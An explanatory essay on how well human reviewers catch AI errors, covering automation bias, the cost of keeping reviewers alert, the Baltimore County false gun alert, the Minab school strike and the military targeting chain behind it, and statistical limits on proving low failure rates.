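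Researchers can't ethically give false advice to doctors who are treating real patients, so trials in clinics have to look for indirect signs of automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote different notes from doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it provides little evidence about whether they would have caught a wrong one.

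Simulations can show that wrong advice misleads trained people and that experience reduces the effect, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in a hospital or a war. The West Point cadets received a bonus of 0.1% of their course points for completing the survey, and nobody would die if they mistook a friendly aircraft for a hostile one. Higher stakes might make people more careful, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites experiments in which participants engaged more when the consequences of an error were more obvious. But the crew of the Vincennes made the wrong choice even though lives were at stake.

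Simulations also contain far more errors than most agencies would accept in a real product. Of the last 40 suggestions to the radiologists, 30% were wrong. Frequent errors give participants a reason for suspicion that reviewers of a more accurate system may not have.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A reviewer who has checked 500 outputs and found nothing wrong will probably check the next one less carefully. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

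A more accurate system can therefore let more errors through. The table shows 10,000 outputs from each of three systems, with invented detection rates.

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors | Share that reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| 2% | 200 | 70% | 60 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 40% | 30 |

Suppose one system makes 1,000 errors and reviewers miss 5% of them, so 50 reach patients. A second system makes only 200 errors on the same cases, but reviewers miss 30% of them, so 60 reach patients. If a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers catch a share *d* of its errors, the share of outputs that are still wrong after review is *e*(1 − *d*). Halving *e* therefore makes patients safer only if the share of errors that reviewers miss less than doubles.

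The third system is the safest of the three, but review contributes little to its safety. If each check takes three minutes, reviewers spend 500 hours on the 10,000 outputs. They catch an error about every half hour with the first system and every 25 hours with the third.

People might miss rare errors because they stop looking or because they look without noticing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) separated these explanations, but its reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the result is not direct evidence about people. The model checked drafts containing figures from company accounts and could look up the original figures one line at a time. It caught 32% of the faulty drafts with one lookup per draft, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. When told the true error rate, it looked up more lines as errors became more common. In one part of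 the test, it corrected the draft all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, so its misses came from not looking.

### What vigilance costs

An agency could pay reviewers to keep looking, but the price rises as the system improves. Suppose that a careful check costs a reviewer $1 in effort and always finds an error if there is one, and that a hospital pays a bonus whenever the final record is right. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by *e*. It is worth the effort only if

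bonus > $1 / *e*.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) explains that, to make careful review worthwhile, payments based on accuracy must grow in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate, because a reviewer can earn nearly as much by approving everything. In a simple version of a result by Bastani and Cachon (2025), the bonus has to exceed $10 when one output in ten is wrong and $1,000 when one in 1,000 is. The 2026 paper proposes a payment scheme that keeps the cost finite even when the AI is almost perfect.

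A hospital could also plant known errors. If 5% of the records contain one and reviewers can't tell which, a bonus of just over $20 for each planted error they find makes checking worthwhile, however rare the real errors are. The hospital pays the bonus on one record in 20, which averages about $1 per record. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to find only the planted ones. The hospital also has to remove the planted errors afterwards.

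Motivated reviewers still run out of time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* the time needed to review one properly and *C* the reviewers' total time. Someone who works eight hours and needs six minutes per alert can review 80 alerts a day. If the software sends her 400, she can review a fifth of them properly or spend 72 seconds on each. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who had less time per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average.

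If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff only delays the overload by 2.6 years. Naito's argument applies to institutions where anyone can submit work, such as courts and journals. He excludes hospitals that control their own caseload. A police tip line would be more like a court, since anyone can send in a tip.

Reviewers can save time by checking only the outputs in which the system has low confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) with an AI fact-checker that judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. On its own, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. They then gave people the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or lower. The majority vote among people was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the human answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with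 people checking only 15% of the sentences.

The published rates also imply that about 125 of the fact-checker's 236 errors were above the confidence threshold, where nobody looked.

### Which remedies work

Research better supports giving reviewers evidence they can check than giving them the machine's verdict. In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues varied which parts of the AI fact-checker's work people saw on the 280 difficult sentences. People without help were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw the web pages it had found and the passages it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Seeing this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong.

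When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence, they were right up to 86% of the time if the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help if it was wrong. Overall, their accuracy did not measurably improve. In a later round, after the participants had become better at checking facts, evidence alone no longer improved their accuracy, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced it.

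Showing the machine's uncertainty has had mixed results. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people problems on which the AI was wrong four times out of ten. On visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probabilities for each option corrected 37.5% of its errors, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a written explanation from a language model, but the differences between the formats were not statistically significant. On logic questions from an American law school entrance test, people who saw the explanations corrected the most errors, 47.5%, compared with 35.0% for those who saw probabilities and 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. Each group had only 20 people, and even the best one failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

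An interface can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed what a task required and what the AI had assumed. Participants found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. If a hospital judged such a display by whether its staff liked it, it might buy one that doesn't make their decisions more accurate.

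Reviewers can also decide before they see the output. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, but it can make people stick to their own mistakes. In one of the studies by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered visual puzzles before they saw the AI's answers. For each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a scale of one to five, their odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI fell by about 42%. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answers, although they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Everyone answered first, so the study can't show how they would have done if they had seen the AI's answers first. Deciding first also takes up much of the time that the software was supposed to save.

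General warnings have the weakest support. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by its particular falsehoods. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, helping people detect errors in three kinds of task. With a warning such as "this scribe often confuses fifteen and fifty", a doctor would know to check those numbers.

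Some agencies might require reviewers to write down their reasons. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues compare tested such a rule. It could make reviewers look more carefully, but a hurried reviewer can copy the machine's explanation or write "photographs match". A rule that required evidence other than the output would be harder to satisfy without checking, and it would give supervisors something to verify.

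### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a packet of Doritos. Omnilert's software, which searches the school district's camera images for guns, flagged him as possibly armed. The following times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

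| Time | What people did |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's system issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school security officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police station |
| 7:23 pm | The first police officer arrived |

Officers pointed guns at Allen and his friends, handcuffed them and found no weapon.

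People had reviewed the image twice before the principal saw it. Omnilert's staff thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it within seconds, according to the company's statement in CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. The three officials then reached the right conclusion in about two minutes. They had the image and the training, and the district's rules gave them the authority to decide whether to cancel the alert. The principal had received the alert only for information.

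The state's education inspector general investigated how the principal came to act on a cancelled alert. The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation came in a separate text message, which someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook. The principal tried to contact the security staff, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

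Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. None of them stopped the response. The officers who drove to the school were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which didn't mention the software or the cancellation. The four students sued in November 2026. They claim that the officers had the photograph but didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. They also claim that the alert had a confidence rating of 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has ruled on these claims.

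Omnilert and the school superintendent said the system had worked as intended because it raised a possible threat for people to assess. That account is fair for events up to 7:06 pm, but the cancellation applied only inside Omnilert's system and could not stop a phone call. The inspector general also warned that the schools lose control of alert notifications once the police become involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

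The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports this as a 99% false alert rate. That doesn't quite follow, because an alert for a police officer's own gun would be correct and still need no response. Even so, an unreviewed alert is weak evidence of a threat, which is why the security staff's decision mattered so much.

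Omnilert defends sending reviewers so many doubtful images by arguing that missing a real gun is the worst outcome. Reviewers can't correct such a miss, because they never receive an alert. In January 2025, the company's software failed to detect the handgun that a student used in a fatal shooting at a school in Nashville. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a survivor has sued. Omnilert's chief executive said the gun had not been visible to the cameras.

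In Baltimore County, the inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train senior staff and police twice a year, and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The investigators could not confirm that staff had received the in-person training the district described, because nobody supplied attendance records. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Training would help with that, but so would a simple change to the text message. If its link had opened a page marked "cancelled", the principal would have seen the officials' decision before the photograph.

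## Errors that pass through a chain: military targeting

Officials cancelled the false gun alert in Baltimore County, but armed police still responded to it. Armed forces use much longer sequences of people, databases and programs, often called kill chains, to turn intelligence into an attack. A wrong observation can pass through every stage of a kill chain, and correct ones can also get lost along the way.

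An error can pass through a targeting chain even if no part malfunctions. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks because it was one when an analyst last looked. The database returns the entry exactly as somebody typed it, a map program shows the building in the right place, a lawyer correctly advises that an army may attack a barracks, and the missile lands where the crew aimed it. If the building has since become a school, the army has destroyed a school. A test for fabricated outputs would not catch the error, because the label is out of date, not fabricated.

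### From collection to strike

The table divides a targeting chain into six stages. Real chains differ in detail and often go back a stage or two.

| Stage | What happens | How an error can survive good work |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Satellites, drones and phone taps supply images and calls | The newest image of a site may be years old |
| Recognition | Analysts or software label what an image shows | A correct label for an old image may be wrong today |
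| Fusion | Software combines reports about the same place | Three reports that copy one database entry look like three sources |
| Nomination | Planners choose sites for a target list, often from software's suggestions | A high rank reflects a site's military value if the label is right |
| Review | Analysts, lawyers and commanders examine the proposal | A lawyer assesses an attack on a naval building without asking whether it still is one |
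| Strike | A crew launches the weapon | The weapon hits the coordinates precisely |

Recognition is the easiest of these to test, because testers can show software and people the same images. According to Democracy Now!, the Pentagon launched Project Maven, its best-known AI programme, in 2017 to identify targets faster. Air Force Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Bloomberg published these Pentagon figures in 2024, so they may not apply to the current software.

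The 60% figure also doesn't show how often Maven overlooks a tank or how often it labels a bus as one. Camouflage makes targets harder to identify. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the enemy hides them.

Errors in nomination are harder to measure, especially when the target is a person. *'Lavender'* (2024), an article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to describe a system of that name used in Israel's war in Gaza. The officers said Lavender had at one stage marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a sample check had found errors in about 10% of cases. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

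At that speed, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The check could expose a mistake only if the target was a woman, so it did not protect men whom the software had wrongly marked. The 10% figure is also uncertain, because it depends on intelligence officers' judgement of who was a militant.

Israel's army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The error rate and review time are therefore officially unconfirmed. A database that combines sources can also pass on their errors.

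### Four stages that are each 95% right

Suppose a chain has four stages, and each is right in 95% of cases. If their errors are independent, all four are right in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 81%

of cases. But the stages of a targeting chain often share data, and one old photograph can mislead them all. The table shows how much this matters.

| When the stages err | All four right | All four wrong |
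|---|---|---|
| Never on the same case | 80% | 0% |
| Independently | 81% | 0.0006% |
| Always on the same cases | 95% | 5% |

In some chains, the result depends on every stage. One program might transcribe a phone call, a second translate it, a third extract an address and a fourth find the address on a map. A mistake at any stage can make the result wrong, so the chain's reliability depends on how often all four are right. If the stages tend to make mistakes on the same calls, the chain is right more often than multiplying their accuracy rates would suggest, because fewer calls are affected.

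In other chains the stages check the same claim, and a wrong target gets through only if every stage misses the error. If four independent checks each missed 5% of wrong targets, together they would let through about 6 in a million. If the checks always failed on the same cases, they would let through 50,000, or 8,000 times as many.

Targeting chains contain both kinds of stage. An army that multiplies its reviewers' error rates will greatly overestimate its safety if all the reviewers read the same database entry. If 5% of the entries on a target list are wrong and nobody looks beyond the database, about 5% of the targets will be wrong however well trained the reviewers are.

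### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The most detailed account of the cause is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. It relies on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who described an accumulation of small failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

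The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times reports that the walls were complete and the school had separate entrances by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website and had been visible online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

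An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to MIDB, the military's main targeting database. MIDB still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes MIDB as a system from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB, so it was predictable that the analyst's note would not reach it.

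Staff looked at the building several more times without correcting the entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine's office complained that the military had continued to revalidate the school as a legitimate target. Revalidation can make a target seem better supported even when the reviewer consults only the old entry or an old image, which adds no new evidence. The invented football match in Birmingham gained credibility in much the same way, moving from an email to a plan and then a report.

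The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, which could have caught the error separately. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, said staff knew the list was out of date. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, the office stopped updating the list after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff.

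### A thousand targets in a day

The outdated entry became dangerous when the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Palantir's Maven Smart System to prepare the targets. Maven is a much broader product than the recognition software in the 2024 figures. It combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan each stage from target selection to the attack. Staff had once needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes, according to the officials.

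Maven listed the school, still under its old military label, as a recommended target for the first day. Some Centcom staff expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the Los Angeles Times found no clear reason for that expectation. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label remained high through later reviews by intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders. The reviewers could all agree because they were relying on the same wrong information.

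*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, senior military officers had received warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said that commanders went ahead for reasons of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. It is unclear whether this platform was Maven.

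The warnings make it harder to attribute the strike to blind trust in software. If CNN's sources are right, software flagged the age of the data, and the officers who received the warnings had the authority to delay the attacks. But staff lower down may not have seen the warnings, so CNN's account and the blind-trust explanation could both be true.

Another possible check was a review by the teams that try to reduce harm to civilians. Their work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target and suggesting less risky ways to attack it. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. The Pentagon had cut these teams by about 90%, and Centcom's own team had gone from ten people to one. None of the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve them in planning.

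The cuts could have reduced how long specialists had to check each target. The New Indian Express reports that planners had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days. If that meant three days and each specialist worked 12 hours a day, one person would have had about two minutes per target, ten people about 22 minutes, and 28 people about an hour. Twenty-eight is a small team for an operation of this size, so the pace alone didn't make careful checks impossible.

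### Death tolls and the unpublished report

Several strikes hit the compound, and rescuers found many bodies they could not recognise, which makes the dead hard to count. Iranian state media reported that the strikes killed 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people were killed, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

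The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, identified 157 of the dead by name. Of these, 123 were children aged 13 or under and 34 were adults, most of them school staff. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. This is the best-supported estimate because other researchers can check the names, although Iran's restrictions on journalists and the internet made the work difficult.

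In mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had still not published its report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the congressional elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The officer in charge of the inquiry had submitted a version to Centcom in April, according to Cohen.

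The military had also not ordered the standard review after a major strike, in which analysts study all the imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources considered the omission unprecedented, but a US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace the review. Outsiders therefore depend on anonymous officials, who may emphasise the failures of other offices. For example, Bloomberg's sources stressed Maven and the staff cuts, while CNN's stressed the commanders who bypassed warnings.

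In September, without the Pentagon's report, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, the Hindustan Times reports. They said that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". A senior US official responded that the United States does not target civilians.

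### What would have happened without the AI?

The strike has several competing explanations. One way to compare them is to ask, for each suspected cause, whether the missiles would still have hit the school without it. The answer can be no for more than one cause, so blaming the database does not clear the software, or vice versa.

The outdated database entry is the clearest example of an error passing through the chain. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that the military would have removed the building from the target list if it had been labelled a school in the database. His sources blame the people who collect intelligence and compile target lists. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake,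 which they attributed to "human error in wartime".

This explanation fits the target. The base was a fixed site that planners had selected from existing intelligence, whereas Albergotti notes that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. There is no public evidence that a program classified an image of the school as a naval building. Maven's 60% accuracy in recognising objects therefore does little to explain the Minab strike.

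But the entry had been wrong for about a decade before it led to any deaths. That happened only after planners used it in a very large, hurried attack, and Maven helped make an attack of that size possible. Without Maven, planners would have needed more staff, more time or a shorter target list. Staff who did not expect the software to catch outdated data might also have checked the site themselves.

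However, the naval division of the Revolutionary Guard was high on Centcom's list, so planners could have chosen the school without any software. People also made deadly targeting errors before Maven became central to US operations. In August 2021, a misidentification led to a US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Evidence that someone who handled this target skipped a check because of Maven would strengthen the claim that overreliance on AI caused the Minab strike, but officials have not presented any publicly.

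The role of generative AI is even less certain. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a more limited role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents while Maven itself could suggest and rank targets. If Claude proposed the school, engineers would want to know what information it used and whether anyone had tested it for that task. If it only summarised documents about other sites, removing it would not have changed what happened in Minab.

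### Palantir's denial

Palantir denies that it is responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, the Los Angeles Times reports. The company also says there is no evidence that its software caused the Minab strike. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the data entered into Maven. If Maven's specification did not include a check for outdated data, the software worked as agreed.

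That defence concerns whether the product was defective, but the chain could still have been unsafe. Staff believed that Maven performed a check that Palantir says was not its job, so nobody may have performed it. The people familiar with the contracts said that users of such tools often come to expect something different from what the contract specifies. Palantir had some opportunity to notice this, because former senior officers work for it at Centcom's headquarters, keeping the software running. It is not publicly known whether they knew what staff expected.

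A clear on-screen statement that Maven had not checked the age of the intelligence would have removed the misunderstanding, but it might not have prevented the strike. General warnings often have little effect on how people use AI, and senior commanders reportedly bypassed more specific ones. Showing the date of the latest image beside each target would have given reviewers information they could act on.

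### Would better software have caught the error?

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. These functions have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter. This shows that such a check was technically possible, but not that it would have flagged the school. Testing this independently would require running the new software on the data planners had in February, together with many other correct and incorrect entries.

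Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can process much more information than human analysts. A comparison of recent and old satellite images could have revealed the wall and the entrance, and an internet search could have found the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person.

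This argument is convincing about detection, since the signs of a school were plain and the database error was simple. It is weaker about prevention because someone still has to act on an alert, and CNN's sources say commanders had already bypassed warnings about old data. Albergotti also reports that people would normally have reviewed the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and sent any anomaly for computer analysis. The military already had image-comparison software, but it is unclear whether anyone requested such an analysis for Minab.

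The content of the alert also matters. Reed quotes the law professor Adil Haque, who noted that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than ten years old. An alert based only on age would therefore flag much of the list without showing which sites had changed. If it flagged 700 of 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to review, the work would take 350 hours, and commanders in a hurry would have a reason to ignore all the alerts.

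If five of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and image comparison catches four of them but also flags 10% of the correct ones, reviewers have about 104 targets to check. This takes 52 hours at the same speed, and they would still miss one wrong target. However, an alert that shows a new wall and a playground is much harder to dismiss than a message that the file is old.

Retired general Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, sees a role for both software and people. According to The Decoder, he told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom carried it out.

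Making the step compulsory would prevent a repeat only if the vetting required current evidence. A reviewer who only had to confirm the database entry could have approved the school again, but having to attach a recent image would have revealed the playground. Maven could enforce this rule by blocking any target without a date-stamped image. The rule would slow an opening attack, and commanders would probably want a way to override it for urgent targets. But the naval base in Minab was a fixed site that planners had known about for years, so they could have checked it long before the war began.

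## Testing before use: how much evidence shows a low failure rate

The Pentagon could test Maven's new checks on database entries that it already knows to be wrong. Such a test can prove that a system sometimes fails, but it can't rule out failure. It can only show that failures are probably rarer than some limit, which depends mainly on the number of cases tested.

### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital tests software that listens to consultations and writes down drug doses, and the software gets all *n* doses in the test right. If the chance of a wrong dose is *p* each time and the doses are independent, the chance of *n* right ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

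(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 error-free doses, the hospital can claim an error rate below 1 in 100. It needs about 30,000 error-free doses to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000.

The 95% means that if the software's error rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, at least 95% of tests this large would produce at least one error. It is not the probability that the claim is true.

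If the hospital finds a single error, it must test more doses to make the same claim. The table shows how many it must test to claim an error rate below 1 in 10,000.

| Errors found in the test | Doses needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

Somebody also has to know the right answer in every case. If a pharmacist takes one minute to listen to a recording and check the dose, checking 30,000 doses takes 500 hours. Many published tests include far fewer cases. The British test of Idemia's face recognition software included 3,914 searches without a false match. Even if those searches had all been independent, they would support an upper limit on the false match rate of only about 1 in 1,300.

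### Failure rates too low to test

Critical systems in airliners must often fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider this requirement reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given system in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

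By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. At NASA, Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but one failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

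They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how quickly the failure rate falls and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a command and control system, where increasing the amount of testing nearly 12-fold increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold.

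The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's answer. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers, like language models, tend to go wrong on the same hard cases. Testing can't rule out very low rates of joint failure either. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, there is a 92% chance that this won't happen during a 100-year test.

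Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what someone with no other information should expect after software has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. They calculated the chance that it will run for a further time *t* as

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

Software that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, and a 95% chance of running for another 53. To expect more, a buyer needs other reasons to trust the software, such as the developer's record. But a short record adds little. By a similar formula, if a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products out of ten, the next has an 11/12, or 92%, chance of being reliable enough.

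The argument is weaker for tasks that people already do badly. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk because surgeons also make mistakes. If a tired doctor gets 3% of the statements in her notes wrong, a hospital can show that the software is probably no worse by checking only about 100 independent statements and finding no errors.

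Tests can also run faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could show that software which receives one input a month meets even the aviation requirement, if each test took a tenth of a second. Software that proposes targets for rare attacks may receive inputs just as rarely, but testing it this way would require somebody to establish the right answer to each of about 14 million test cases.

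In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheaper computers have made very large simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation resembles real use and whether the program that checks the outputs does so correctly. They also argue that how low a failure rate can be shown depends on the system and the evidence available, rejecting a common reading of their earlier work that no software can be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. A nuclear shutdown program with a few lines of code, for example, may allow much stronger claims than an air traffic control network.

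### Driverless cars

Driving is a good test of these arguments because the outcome is usually clear and millions of human drivers provide a comparison. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers or safer.

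| What the test should show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

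The figure of 275 million miles comes from applying the rule of three to deaths. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks. She argued that widespread use would be the true test, and that overly strict safety standards might prevent it from ever happening.

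Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has almost reached the shortest of these distances for deaths. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026).

This doesn't show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the evidence would fall just short of the 95% level. With one death, whoever was at fault, the evidence would be much weaker, because drivers with the ordinary human rate would have a 21% chance of one death or none. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

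The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same areas.

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |

These gaps are too large to be luck, but they vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle hit the rear of another, where human drivers would have had 169.

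Waymo compiled the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that a federal regulator requires, and it publishes the data for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles. It counted only crashes serious enough that police reports would probably have been required. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's rate of these crashes 68% below that of human drivers.

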